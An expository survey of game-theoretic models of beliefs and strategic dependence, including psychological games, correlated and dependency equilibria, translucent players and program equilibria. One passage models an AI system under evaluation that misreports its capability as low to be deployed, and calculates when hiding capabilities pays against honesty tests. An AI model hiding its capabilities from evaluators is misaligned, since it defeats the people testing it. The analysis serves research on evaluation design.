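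The model can represent some players who care about what others believe. Suppose a teacher asks a pupil a yes-or-no question, and the pupil has no idea of the answer. A correct answer is worth 5 to him and passing is worth −2. A wrong answer is worth −5 if his classmate doesn't know the answer either, but −15 if she does, because he would be embarrassed. Guessing is therefore worth 0 on average if she doesn't know and −5 if she does, so he should pass if he thinks she knows with probability above 0.4. The model can represent this case because her belief is about the correct answer, which the state specifies.

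Now suppose he wants to surprise her by giving whichever answer she doesn't expect. Her expectation is a belief about his strategy, and the states don't include his strategy, so no utility function on them can depend on what she expects. Writing a strategy into each type would fix this, but then the modeller could no longer ask what would happen if the same type did something else, as the equilibrium test requires.

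### Utility that depends on what others expect

In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced *psychological games*, in which utility depends directly on players' beliefs about strategies, on their beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. In their opening example, a woman can send a man flowers or chocolates and enjoys surprising him. If he thinks flowers more likely, she prefers to send chocolates, and vice versa. Sending either gift for certain is not an equilibrium, because he would expect it, so the only equilibrium is for her to send each with probability 1/2. An ordinary finite game in which only one player moves always has an equilibrium without randomising, so no payoffs assigned to the two gifts could reproduce this result.

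The original theory let a player's utility depend only on her own beliefs. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg extended it in 2009 to include other players' beliefs. Their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, covers guilt, anger, reciprocity and concern for one's image. One example is a traveller who feels guilty if she tips a taxi driver less than he expects. If she has $20, tips $t$ and the driver expects $e$, her utility is

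$$20-t-g\max(e-t,0),$$

where $g$ measures how easily she feels guilty. Suppose $g=2$ and he expects $5. Each dollar she holds back from the $5 saves her 1 and costs her 2 in guilt, so she tips exactly $5. She would have tipped $10 if he had expected $10. Every tip from $0 to $20 is therefore an equilibrium, and a modeller who knows only her preferences cannot predict what she will pay.

This calculation holds the driver's expectation fixed while she considers different tips. If he could tell what she had decided, a smaller tip would also lower his expectation, so she would never feel guilty and would tip nothing. Like this calculation, psychological games normally treat a player's beliefs as given when she chooses.

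Economists have used both approaches to model people who compare what they get with what they expected. In Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's *personal equilibrium*, the expectation stays fixed while the person considers departing from her plan. In their *choice-acclimating personal equilibrium*, her choice determines the expectation. Battigalli and Dufwenberg associate this version with irreversible choices made some time before the outcome is known.

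A modeller also has to specify what players learn after the last move, although this makes no difference in an ordinary game. Suppose people's favourite brightness of clothing is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the fashionable taste is 1. A person loses the square of the gap between the brightness she wears and her favourite, plus the square of the gap between 1 and the taste others attribute to her. If others will learn her real taste anyway, someone whose favourite is 1.6 loses 0.36 by wearing 1.6 and 0.72 by wearing 1, so she dresses as she likes. If they see only her clothes, there is an equilibrium in which everyone wears 1. She then loses 0.36 by wearing 1, but would lose 1 by wearing 1.6 if people assume that anyone not wearing 1 has the most extreme taste.

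### Intended and actual strategies

Bjorndahl and colleagues extend Bayesian games by giving each player two strategies. Her *intended* strategy depends on her type, so the states specify it and other players can have beliefs about it. She chooses her *actual* strategy freely, as in an ordinary Bayesian game. For example, she may intend to exercise and then stay on the sofa. Utility can depend on both strategies, so the model can represent surprise, guilt or disappointment.

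In equilibrium, every type must do what it intended. But to test whether a player would gain by deviating, the modeller varies only her actual strategy, keeping her intention and everyone's beliefs about it fixed. An equilibrium is a set of intentions that nobody wants to abandon when everybody knows what each type intends. This resembles ratifiability, except that other people hold the expectations as well as the agent.

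The surprise example has the same structure as the choice between flowers and chocolates. Ann gets 1 if she sends a gift that Bob was certain she would not send, and 0 otherwise. She is either sentimental or practical. Bob is certain which she is, although he may be wrong, and Ann is certain what he thinks.

Suppose Ann believes that Bob is wrong about her type. If the sentimental and practical types both intend to send flowers, Bob expects flowers whichever type he thinks she is. Ann would do better to surprise him with chocolates, so these intentions are not an equilibrium. If instead the sentimental type intends to send flowers and the practical type chocolates, a sentimental Ann thinks that Bob takes her for practical and expects chocolates. Flowers will surprise him, so she keeps to her intention. A practical Ann keeps to hers for the same reason, so these intentions are an equilibrium.

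If Bob knows Ann's type, and she knows that he does, then he expects whichever gift she intends to send. She would do better to send the other one, so no equilibrium exists.

Allowing Ann to randomise doesn't always produce an equilibrium. In another of their examples, which again assumes that Bob knows Ann's type, she prefers to send flowers unless he is certain she intends to, in which case she prefers to send chocolates. If she intends to leave any chance of chocolates, he isn't certain of flowers, so she would rather send flowers for sure. If she intends to send flowers for sure, he is certain of it, so she would rather send chocolates. In the 1989 example, the woman was willing to randomise because she was indifferent when the man thought the gifts equally likely. Here Ann's preference switches without passing through a point of indifference. A modeller who puts strategies into the states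 therefore loses the guarantee that a finite Bayesian game has an equilibrium when randomising is allowed.

Bjorndahl and colleagues proved that every psychological game has a corresponding game with intentions that represents the same preferences. The equilibria of the psychological game correspond to the equilibria of the game with intentions in which everyone correctly expects the strategies that the players use. The equilibrium in which Bob misjudges Ann is not one of these.

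It also requires the players to have different priors. Suppose they shared a prior that gave some probability to Ann being sentimental. All of that probability would have to go to states in which Bob is certain she is practical. But in those states Bob, having updated the same prior, would have to give some probability to her being sentimental, so he could not be certain she is practical.

### States that include every player's choice

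In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) included every player's actual choice in each state, along with everything else that anyone might be uncertain about. The players share a prior over these states. Each receives private information, which includes her own action but usually not the others'. A player is *Bayes rational* at a state if, given her information there, no other action has a higher expected utility.

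Aumann proved that if every player is Bayes rational at every state, the probabilities of the different action profiles form a *correlated equilibrium*. Suppose a mediator picks an action profile at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player which action to take. The probabilities are a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' recommended actions are statistically independent.

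In Aumann's example, which fits two drivers meeting on a narrow road, the payoffs to Ann and Bob are as follows.

| | Bob yields | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator picks each of the three profiles other than the crash with probability 1/3. If he tells Ann to yield, she thinks Bob is equally likely to yield or drive on. Yielding is then worth 4 and driving on 3.5. If he tells her to drive on, she knows that Bob will yield, so driving on is worth 7 and yielding 6. She obeys either way, and so does Bob. Each gets 5 on average, compared with 4.67 in the Nash equilibrium where both randomise independently. Aumann's theorem doesn't require an actual mediator, because the players' private information can correlate their choices instead.

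The proof takes only a few lines. Let $a_i(\omega)$ be player $i$'s action in state $\omega$, and let $a_{-i}(\omega)$ be the others' actions. If $I$ is any set of states that she can't tell apart, Bayes rationality means that for every alternative action $b$,

$$E[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\mid I]\ge E[u_i(b,a_{-i})\mid I].$$

Multiplying by the probability of $I$ and summing over all her possible information gives the condition for a correlated equilibrium. The same $a_{-i}$ and the same probabilities appear on both sides, so the proof assumes that the others would have acted the same way if she had chosen $b$.

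The assumption is easy to miss because the model has no state in which she receives the same information and chooses $b$. Board points out that Aumann's definition therefore doesn't let players evaluate what would happen if they deviated from their actual choices. He adds a causal structure that does, and uses it to define causal rationality. This definition is equivalent to Aumann's if the players' choices are causally independent. Aumann's theorem therefore also holds for causally rational players under this condition, which the modeller has to check.

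Aumann anticipated two other worries. One is that Ann seems to have no choice if the state specifies her action. He replied that the states describe the game from the point of view of an outside observer who doesn't know what the players want to do, and that Ann is as free as ever. The other is that she seems to use her own choice as evidence about Bob's, since she is certain that he will yield when she drives on but not when she yields. According to Aumann, her evidence is the information that led her to choose, not the choice itself. If the mediator told her to yield and she drove on anyway, she should still think Bob equally likely to yield or drive on. The *tickle defence* of evidential decision theory uses the same reasoning and has the same limitation, since both require the agent to be aware of whatever information influences her choice.

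### Knowing a strategy and responding to it

Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, argues that Aumann's assumptions contradict each other. Frahm uses "strategy" for the function $a_i$ that gives a player's action in each state. Anyone who learned the true state in Aumann's model would know what everybody does, so Frahm concludes that the players must know one another's strategies. But if Bob knows Ann's strategy, he would know if she changed it and could change his own in response. Ann then has no reason to hold his strategy fixed when she compares her own strategies.

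His main example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each get one year if both deny the crime and four years if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets five years. Suppose they sit with a lawyer who will announce both pleas in court, so that each can see and respond to any change in the other's plea. If each matches the other's plea, denying leads to one year and confessing to four, so both deny. Without the lawyer, neither can react, and confessing saves a year whatever the other does.

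Frahm represents the difference with a *conjecture function*, $\psi_i$, which gives the strategies that player $i$ expects from the others for each strategy of her own. A rational player maximises

$$E\big[u_i(s_i,\psi_i(s_i))\big].$$

If $\psi_i$ is constant, this is the ordinary best-response calculation. If $\psi_i$ gives the others' true responses, it is the calculation for commitment. Some combinations of responses are impossible. For example, if one prisoner always matches the other's plea and the other always pleads the opposite, no pair of pleas satisfies both.

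Frahm shows that rational players reach a correlated equilibrium if they think the others are rational, believe that nobody can observe their strategies, have correct conjectures and share a prior. He considers this combination rare in real life. In *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium and Bayesian Rationality* he claims more broadly that strategic independence fails in every game with perfect information.

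The argument for a contradiction depends on what it means to know a strategy. Frahm's definition of knowledge requires Bob's conjecture to be correct for every strategy that Ann might have chosen. In Aumann's model, Bob knows only which strategy she actually uses. He could know this and still not notice if she secretly used a different one, so the two assumptions are compatible. But Frahm is right that independence is an extra assumption. Aumann's formal model doesn't state it, and it fails when players can see and respond to one another's changes of strategy.

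### Where the prior comes from

Aumann's theorem starts with probabilities for what the players will do, and critics have asked where a player would get them. In 1982 Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey suggested drawing on psychology. Harsanyi objected that game theory should determine which probabilities are rational when each player expects the others to be rational too. The philosopher Isaac Levi discusses the dispute in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* and reports Kadane and Larkey's point that no principle of Bayesian rationality determines what a player should believe about the others' choices.

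Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, argue that models like Aumann's get the order of explanation backwards. They use a game in which two hunters each get 3 if both hunt a stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 2. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt the stag with probability $p$ expects $3p$ from hunting the stag and $1+p$ from hunting hares, so she should hunt the stag if $p$ is above 1/2. A theorist who sees her hunt the stag can attribute $p=0.9$ to her, and one who sees her hunt hares can attribute $p=0.1$. Each belief makes the corresponding choice rational but doesn't explain it, because the theorist derived the belief from the choice. A belief derived this way also can't help a hunter who is still deciding.

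Lecouteux puts the point more strongly in *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players*, arguing that the players' priors are mathematical artefacts and that the theory really describes people already committed to playing an equilibrium.

Larrouy and Lecouteux propose instead that a player predicts the other by imagining herself in his position. She attributes goals and beliefs to him, works out what she would do in his place, and revises her assumptions if they are inconsistent with his being rational. Her resulting beliefs may depend on her own action, and rational players with such beliefs can justify outcomes that are better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium. But her prediction will be wrong if he reasons differently, for instance if he always picks the option with the best worst case.

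Aumann has a good answer to part of this criticism. He and Adam Brandenburger wrote in 1995 that a system of beliefs is a language for describing what players do and think, and doesn't suggest actions to them. Someone analysing a game from outside can use Aumann's theorem to work out which patterns of behaviour are compatible with everyone being rational and sharing a prior. But the model still doesn't work as advice, because a player who needs a probability for Bob's action has to get it from another source.

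The theorem depends heavily on the shared prior. Aumann defends it by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial, and Savage allowed that two reasonable people with the same evidence might assign different probabilities.

Aumann shows how little remains without a shared prior, using a game in which Bob loses whatever Ann wins. The table gives Ann's winnings.

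| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

With a shared prior, the only correlated equilibrium is for Ann to play top and Bob to play left, and Ann wins 1. Without a shared prior, Ann might alternate between middle and bottom, each time believing with probability 2/3 that Bob will choose the column where she wins 9. Bob might alternate between centre and right, each time believing with probability 2/3 that Ann will choose the row where she loses 9. Each then expects to win 3, and prefers this to the 2 that the safe option would bring. Both are Bayes rational, even though their beliefs can't both be correct.

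### Beliefs about which game is being played

Some recent models drop the shared prior to represent agents who misunderstand their situation. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, start from multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), which are graphs of several agents' decisions, their utilities and chance events. An *II-MAID* (incomplete information MAID) contains a set of possible games. Each possibility $S$ consists of a MAID and every agent's probabilities over the set, so agents can be wrong about the game and about one another's beliefs.

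In their running example, a human tests an AI system whose capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system reports its capability level and receives a payoff of 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if she rejects it. The human can already see the level and is testing the system's honesty, so she deploys it only if the report is true. The system wrongly believes that she sees only the report and that she wants to avoid deploying highly capable systems.

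The system therefore always reports low capabilities and expects to be deployed every time, for a utility of 1. But the human rejects it whenever its capabilities are high, so its average utility is 0.8, whereas honest reports would have given it 1. No shared prior fits this example, because the system is certain of the wrong game even when the human's game is the real one. A prior that produced its beliefs would have to give the real game probability zero.

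Dropping the shared prior also weakens Nash equilibrium. The human is certain that the system's imagined game isn't the real one, so an equilibrium allows her strategy to specify anything for that game, including random choices. The system believes that this game is real and that she knows it, so it would expect her to act in a way it considers irrational. Foxabbott and colleagues instead propose limiting how many levels of beliefs about beliefs each agent has. The modeller starts at the deepest level, where an agent treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, finds the best response there and works back up to the real game.

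Agent $i$ evaluates a policy profile $\pi$ in an II-MAID by

$$\sum_S P_i(S)\,E_S^\pi[u_i],$$

where $E_S^\pi[u_i]$ is its expected utility if the real game is $S$ and everyone follows $\pi$. The policies affect what happens within each game, but $P_i(S)$ is the same whatever they are. For all its freedom about what agents believe, the model keeps the standard assumption that beliefs over possible games don't vary with the policy.

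The assumption would fail if the evaluators chose their test after predicting the system's policy. Suppose the system gives probability $r$ to facing the honesty test. Always reporting low capabilities is worth $1-0.2r$, and honesty is worth $0.8+0.2r$. With $r$ fixed at 0.4, always reporting low is better, by 0.92 to 0.88. But if evaluators use the honesty test on 40% of the systems they expect to be honest and 80% of those they expect to hide their capabilities, and their predictions are accurate, always reporting low is worth only 0.84, less than the 0.88 from honesty. To represent this, the modeller would have to let $P_i(S)$ vary with the policy, or include the evaluators' choice of test in each possible game and specify how it responds to the system's whole policy.

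## Games in which a choice is evidence about other players or visible to them

The usual equilibrium test keeps the other players' behaviour fixed while one player compares her options. Some theorists drop this restriction, often to explain why people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs to Ann and Bob:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
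|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann gets 1 more by defecting, whatever Bob does. Both players defecting is therefore the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium.

Now let $c$ be the probability that Bob cooperates if Ann does, and $d$ the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is worth $3c$ to her and defecting is worth $1+3d$, so cooperating is better by

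$$3(c-d)-1.$$

She should cooperate if doing so raises the probability that Bob cooperates by more than 1/3. Under strategy independence, $c=d$, so she defects. If she thinks instead that Bob will match her choice with probability $r$, cooperating is worth $3r$ and defecting is worth $4-3r$, so cooperating is better when $r$ exceeds 2/3. At $r=0.8$, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting is worth 1.6.

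A modeller who wants to explain cooperation this way has to say why $c$ and $d$ should differ. One choice might be evidence about the other, or Bob might be able to see what Ann is going to do.

### Dependency equilibria

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, starts with a joint probability distribution $p$ over both players' acts, which represents what they believe about each other. It is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act that has positive probability maximises the player's conditional expected utility. For Ann, this means that if $a$ has positive probability, then for every alternative $a'$,

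$$\sum_b p(b\mid a)\,u(a,b)\ \ge\ \sum_b p(b\mid a')\,u(a',b),$$

where $b$ runs over Bob's acts. The same must hold for Bob. The definition of a correlated equilibrium has $p(b\mid a)$ on both sides, because a player who considers disobeying the mediator keeps the beliefs that the instruction gave her. In a dependency equilibrium, she changes her beliefs along with her act.

If both acts have positive probability in the prisoner's dilemma, they must be worth the same, so $c-d$ must be exactly 1/3 for each player. Suppose each cooperates with probability $x$. The only joint distribution that works is then

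| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | $x(1+2x)/3$ | $2x(1-x)/3$ |
| Ann defects | $2x(1-x)/3$ | $(1-x)(3-2x)/3$ |

and each player expects $1+2x$. If $x$ is 1/2, for example, they make the same choice two-thirds of the time and each expects 2.

As $x$ approaches 1, the distribution approaches one in which both players are certain to cooperate and each gets 3. At $x=1$, Ann never defects, so the probability of Bob's act given that she defects is undefined. Spohn avoids this problem by treating such cases as limits of distributions in which every combination of acts has positive probability. In this limit, $d$ approaches 2/3, so defecting would be worth 3, the same as cooperating. Joint cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

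The players' expected payoffs can also differ. Suppose both cooperate with probability 1/4, only Ann cooperates with probability 1/2, and both defect with probability 1/4. Ann expects 1 whichever act she chooses, and Bob expects 3 whichever he chooses. Ann can't do worse, because Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove in *Dependency Equilibria* that no player's expected payoff can be lower than what she could guarantee herself.

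Spohn and his colleagues also prove that any combination of acts at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. Good outcomes can therefore always be equilibria if the players have suitable beliefs, but so can some very bad ones. Suppose two people each get 2 if both say "high", 1 if both say "low", and 0 otherwise. If each is sure that the other will say the opposite of whatever she says, every option is worth 0 to her, and always failing to coordinate is an equilibrium. To predict cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a modeller therefore needs a further reason to choose the best equilibrium.

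### What could make the choices depend on each other

Spohn thought of dependency equilibria in 1982 but put the idea aside, because it seemed to require a causal loop in which each player's act influenced the other's. He later decided that a common cause could make the acts dependent on each other without such a loop. People's acts result from their beliefs and desires, and two criminals who have worked together for years may have shaped each other's beliefs and desires long before the police separate them.

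But a common cause doesn't by itself give Ann a reason to cooperate, just as the smoking lesion gives Susan no good reason to abstain. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, accepts this and bases his argument on when people decide. His first example is the toxin puzzle. A woman will get $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight finds that she intends to drink a toxin the next day, which would make her feel seasick. By then the money no longer depends on what she does, so she seems to have no reason to drink the toxin. If she foresees this, it is hard to see how she could intend to drink it at midnight.

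Spohn answers that she can decide once, before the scan, and not reconsider. Her decision then causes both the result of the scan and the drinking, and deciding to drink has better effects overall than deciding not to. He reasons the same way about Newcomb's problem. The agent should take one box if she made up her mind early enough for her decision to cause the prediction, but both boxes if something earlier caused both her decision and the prediction.

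Spohn accepts that defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is the only rational choice if the players' decisions can't influence each other. For cooperation to be rational, the two decisions would have to influence each other before either player acts.

In an imaginary dialogue, Spohn raises the main objection to his view, which is that once Ann is in her cell, she can no longer influence Bob and would be better off defecting. He calls this the hardest question of all. A woman who isn't really committed to drinking the toxin loses $10,000, whereas Ann would only be harming Bob. Spohn asks why there couldn't be joint commitments that neither person could rationally break, and says he needs to defend cooperation only as one rational possibility.

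The objection seems right. Their shared history may explain why Ann expects Bob to do as she does, but it doesn't give her a causal reason not to reopen her decision when doing so would gain her 1. An evidential decision theorist can use dependency equilibria without this part of the argument, since she only needs her choice to be evidence about Bob's.

### Evidential equilibria and magical thinking

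Other economists use similar mathematics to describe how people reason, without claiming that people should reason this way. In Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2012), *Evidential Equilibria in Static Games*, each player has a *social projection function* that gives her expectations about the others for each of her own acts, like Frahm's conjecture function. In an *evidential equilibrium*, each player chooses the best act according to her own function, even if the function is wrong. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will match her with probability 0.8, and Bob thinks Ann will match him with probability 0.5. Then Ann cooperates, Bob defects, and Ann gets 0.

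A *consistent* evidential equilibrium also requires the players' expectations to be correct. If Ann and Bob are each certain that the other will make the same choice they do, both cooperate, as each expected. But the outcome tests only their beliefs about the act they chose, so Ann never finds out whether Bob would have defected if she had.

If every player's social projection function is constant, a consistent evidential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Spohn and his colleagues say that in two-player games it is essentially the same as a dependency equilibrium. With more players the two concepts differ, because a social projection function treats the other players' acts as independent of one another.

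Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, use one number per player. A player whose degree of magical thinking is $m$ acts as if there were a probability $m$ that her opponent will copy her. Otherwise, she expects the opponent to act independently and cooperate with some probability $q$. In the notation used earlier,

$$c=m+(1-m)q,\qquad d=(1-m)q,$$

so $c-d=m$, and she cooperates if $m$ is above 1/3. If the players' degrees of magical thinking are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two-thirds of them cooperate.

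Daley and Sadowski's main result is a representation theorem. It gives conditions on people's choices across different prisoner's dilemmas that hold exactly when people behave as the model predicts. One condition is that someone who is willing to defect in one game must not prefer to cooperate in another where the gain from defecting is larger. The choices also reveal each person's $m$. Suppose defecting gains a player $g$ instead of 1, whatever the other player does. The player should then switch to defecting when $g$ exceeds $2m/(1-m)$, so someone who switches at a gain of 2 has an $m$ of 1/2.

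The experimenter can then use the same numbers to predict what people will do in other games. Groups that cooperate more in prisoner's dilemmas should also settle on the better outcome in a wider range of coordination games. This makes the model easier to test than one the experimenter has to adjust for each game.

Daley and Sadowski regard magical thinking as a mistake, because players behave as though their choices could influence an opponent's when they can't. They point out that an evidential decision theorist who thinks her opponent is like her would make the same choices as a magical thinker. Behaviour in these games therefore can't show whether a player believes that she influences the other player or only treats her own choice as evidence about what the other player will do. Spohn and his colleagues object that calling the behaviour magical assumes that players believe they have this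 influence.

### Players who may notice a change of plan

A player can sometimes influence another player's choice, because people unintentionally reveal their plans. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, imagine two firms that are each deciding whether to sue the other. Each has to discuss its plans with its board, and the discussion may leak. If a firm thinks the other would hear of a planned lawsuit and sue in return, it may be better off not suing. Halpern and Pass call players *translucent* if others may detect a change in their strategy.

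*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) applies the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann intends to cooperate and thinks that Bob will cooperate with probability $g$. She also thinks that if she changes her mind, there is a probability $t$ that he will notice and defect too. Then $c=g$ and $d=(1-t)g$, so $c-d=tg$, and she keeps to her plan if $tg$ is above 1/3. If she is 80% confident that Bob will cooperate, the chance of his noticing has to be above about 42%. If she is less than one-third confident, she should defect even if he is certain to notice, because $tg$ cannot exceed $g$.

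Halpern and Pass represent this in general by starting, as Aumann did, with states that specify everyone's strategy. They add a function that gives, for each state, the state that would result if a given player switched to a given strategy. Ann evaluates her current strategy using her actual beliefs, and each alternative using the beliefs this function gives her. The modeller can therefore specify whether the other players would react to a switch.

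Halpern and Pass explain why it is awkward to model the leak as a move in a larger game instead. A player who hears a leak may change plans, this change may leak too, and the modeller has no natural place to stop adding moves.

They then show that if everyone is rational, everyone believes the others would still be rational even if she switched strategies, and so on, the possible strategies are those that survive repeated removal of *minimax dominated* strategies. A strategy is minimax dominated if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. Cooperating can yield 3 and defecting can yield as little as 1, so neither dominates the other in this sense and both survive. If a player's switch never changes the others' strategies or beliefs, only defecting survives. Rationality alone therefore rules out very little when players are translucent, and any prediction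 has to come from the probabilities of detection.

In most experiments, players sit at computers and never meet, so they can't see whether another player looks guilty. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring expectations from everyday life into the laboratory, where they arguably don't apply. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. On this account, people who cooperate in the laboratory believe that their choices causally influence other players, as those choices often would in everyday life.

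### Programs that read each other

Complete visibility is easier to arrange for computer programs than for people. In a *program equilibrium*, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and outputs an act. Suppose both submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Ann submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. This pair of programs is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

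A program can refer to its own text without circularity because program text can be treated as data, which lets a program read a copy of itself. This also avoids the endless series of strategies in an earlier approach. As Halpern and Pass recount, Nigel Howard in the 1960s let players choose strategies that respond to others' strategies, then strategies that respond to those, and so on.

Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least her minimax payoff, the lowest the others could hold her to. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1. The equilibrium payoffs can be unequal. For example, Ann's program could always cooperate with Bob's, while Bob's tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate with hers, and each defects against any other program. Ann then gets 1.5 on average and Bob 3.5, but neither would gain by submitting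 a different program.

The identity test is fragile because one extra space in Bob's program would make both programs defect. It also works only if the players cannot change programs after reading each other's.

Bob's act depends causally on Ann's program, because his program reads hers. But the equilibrium test holds Bob's program fixed while varying Ann's, so strategy independence holds for programs but not for acts. Bob's program serves as a response state, specifying what he will do for each program Ann might submit.

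The table compares the models by how much Ann's cooperating raises the probability that Bob cooperates.

| Model | What the modeller adds | $c-d$ for a cooperator | Does Ann's choice affect Bob's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency equilibrium | A joint distribution over acts | 1/3 or more | No, but Spohn appeals to earlier influence between their decisions |
| Evidential equilibrium | A social projection function for each player | $2r-1$, if she expects a match with probability $r$ | No |
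| Magical thinking | A degree $m$ for each player | $m$ | No, but she acts as if it did |
| Translucent players | What others would do if she switched | $tg$ | Yes, if Bob can detect the switch |
| Program equilibrium | A choice of programs that read each other | 1, with the identity test | Yes, through the program she submits |

### Giving the predictor something to gain

The predictor in Newcomb's problem usually has no goals. Spohn, following an analysis that Reinhard Selten and Ulrike Leopold published in 1982, describes a version in which the predictor is a player who gets 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. The agent's payoffs keep the order of the original prizes:

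| | Predicts one box | Predicts two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 2 | 0 |
| Agent takes two boxes | 3 | 1 |

If neither the agent nor the predictor can observe or influence the other, the agent takes both boxes because doing so is dominant. The predictor expects this, and the agent gets 1. If the agent can commit to one box before the prediction and the predictor sees this, the predictor expects one box and she gets 2. If the predictor has to commit first, she again takes both. The modeller now has to decide only who can commit first and whether the other can see it, rather than whether an act is evidence about a prediction.

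In Spohn's account of Newcomb's problem, the agent in effect commits first by deciding early. This account doesn't carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma, which is often described as a Newcomb's problem in which each player predicts the other. Newcomb's predictor only wants to predict correctly, but Bob wants a high payoff. If Ann commits to cooperating and Bob sees it, he defects and gets 4.

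Ann needs a conditional commitment. Spohn describes a proposal by John Harsanyi and Selten in which she first commits herself to cooperating if Bob does. Bob then commits himself to cooperating, because this gives him a payoff of 3 instead of 1. The proposal relies on an outside penalty for breaking a commitment, and Spohn meant his own theory to work without one.

Conditional commitments also make it valuable to go first. Suppose Bob commits before Ann acts, announcing that he will cooperate with probability 0.4 if she cooperates and defect if she defects. Cooperating is now worth 1.2 to Ann and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates and Bob gets 3.6. If Ann had gone first, she could have got 3.6 by making the same offer. If both commit to such demands without seeing the other's, they may both end up with 1.

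### Whether people's beliefs follow their choices

People cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas far more often than the Nash equilibrium predicts. Dhami and al-Nowaihi cite a laboratory study with a cooperation rate of 50%, and a study of a British television show in which 55% of contestants cooperated for stakes above £500 and 74% for smaller stakes. Optimism about other people can't explain this on its own. Someone who cares only about her own payoff and is sure that 74% of people cooperate still increases that payoff by 1 if she defects, unless she thinks the probability that the other player cooperates depends on what she does.

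The best-known evidence that people reason this way comes from Shafir and Tversky's 1992 work, which also included the small-stakes Newcomb experiment. They had students play a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against different opponents, and sometimes told them the opponent's choice first. Students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

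A player who wanted to repay kindness should have been most willing to cooperate after learning that the opponent had cooperated. Daley and Sadowski argue that magical thinking better explains why cooperation fell, because people may feel that they can influence a choice that is still open but not one that they already know about. Evidential decision theorists would also expect cooperation to fall, since a player's own choice is no longer evidence about the opponent's once she knows what the opponent chose. Shafir and Tversky, whose experiment measured choices but not beliefs, called the thinking "quasi-magical" because they doubted that people really believed in the influence.

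Other researchers have asked people directly what they expect others to do. According to a review that Dhami and al-Nowaihi cite, people who cooperate put the probability that others will cooperate at 60–70%, and people who defect give the same range for defection. In a 1977 study, experimenters asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "REPENT". Those who agreed thought that 63.5% of their peers would agree, while those who refused thought that 76.7% would refuse. Psychologists call this the *false consensus effect*. Dhami and al-Nowaihi say that the two figures can't be consistent, because they add up to more than 100%.

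The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied that such beliefs needn't be mistaken, because one's own choice is a sample of one. Suppose Ann considers every share of cooperators from 0% to 100% equally likely. If she sees one randomly chosen person cooperate, then by Bayes' rule she should expect two-thirds of people to cooperate. Her own decision to cooperate supports the same estimate if she has no reason to think herself unusual. By the same reasoning, a defector with the same prior should expect two-thirds of people to defect. The two estimates add up to 133% because the two people have different evidence.

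Dawes's argument is sound, but it gives little support to cooperation. His reasoning makes $c$ equal to 2/3 and $d$ equal to 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 4, this gap of 1/3 leaves even an evidential decision theorist indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If Ann has already seen $n$ other people choose, the gap shrinks to $1/(n+3)$. After ten observations it is 1/13, so she should defect.

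The argument also doesn't excuse people who have plenty of other evidence. Dhami and al-Nowaihi discuss research on US elections by Adeline Delavande and Charles Manski, who point out that polls are public and that a voter probably has very little private information. Voters still overestimated their preferred party's chance of winning.

Surveys of this kind don't show whether people's beliefs guide their choices or the reverse. A defector may convince herself that the other player probably defected too, so that she feels less guilty, and this would produce the same 60–70% figures. The surveys also compare different people, whereas $c$ and $d$ are what one person would believe after each of two choices.

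Bauer and Wolff (2018), in *Biases in Beliefs*, tried to distinguish between these explanations using games in which participants chose among several boxes. They asked some participants how likely their partner was to have chosen each box, some about one person who wasn't their partner, and some about everyone else in the session. Because the experimenters had matched partners at random, standard theory predicts the same answers to all three questions.

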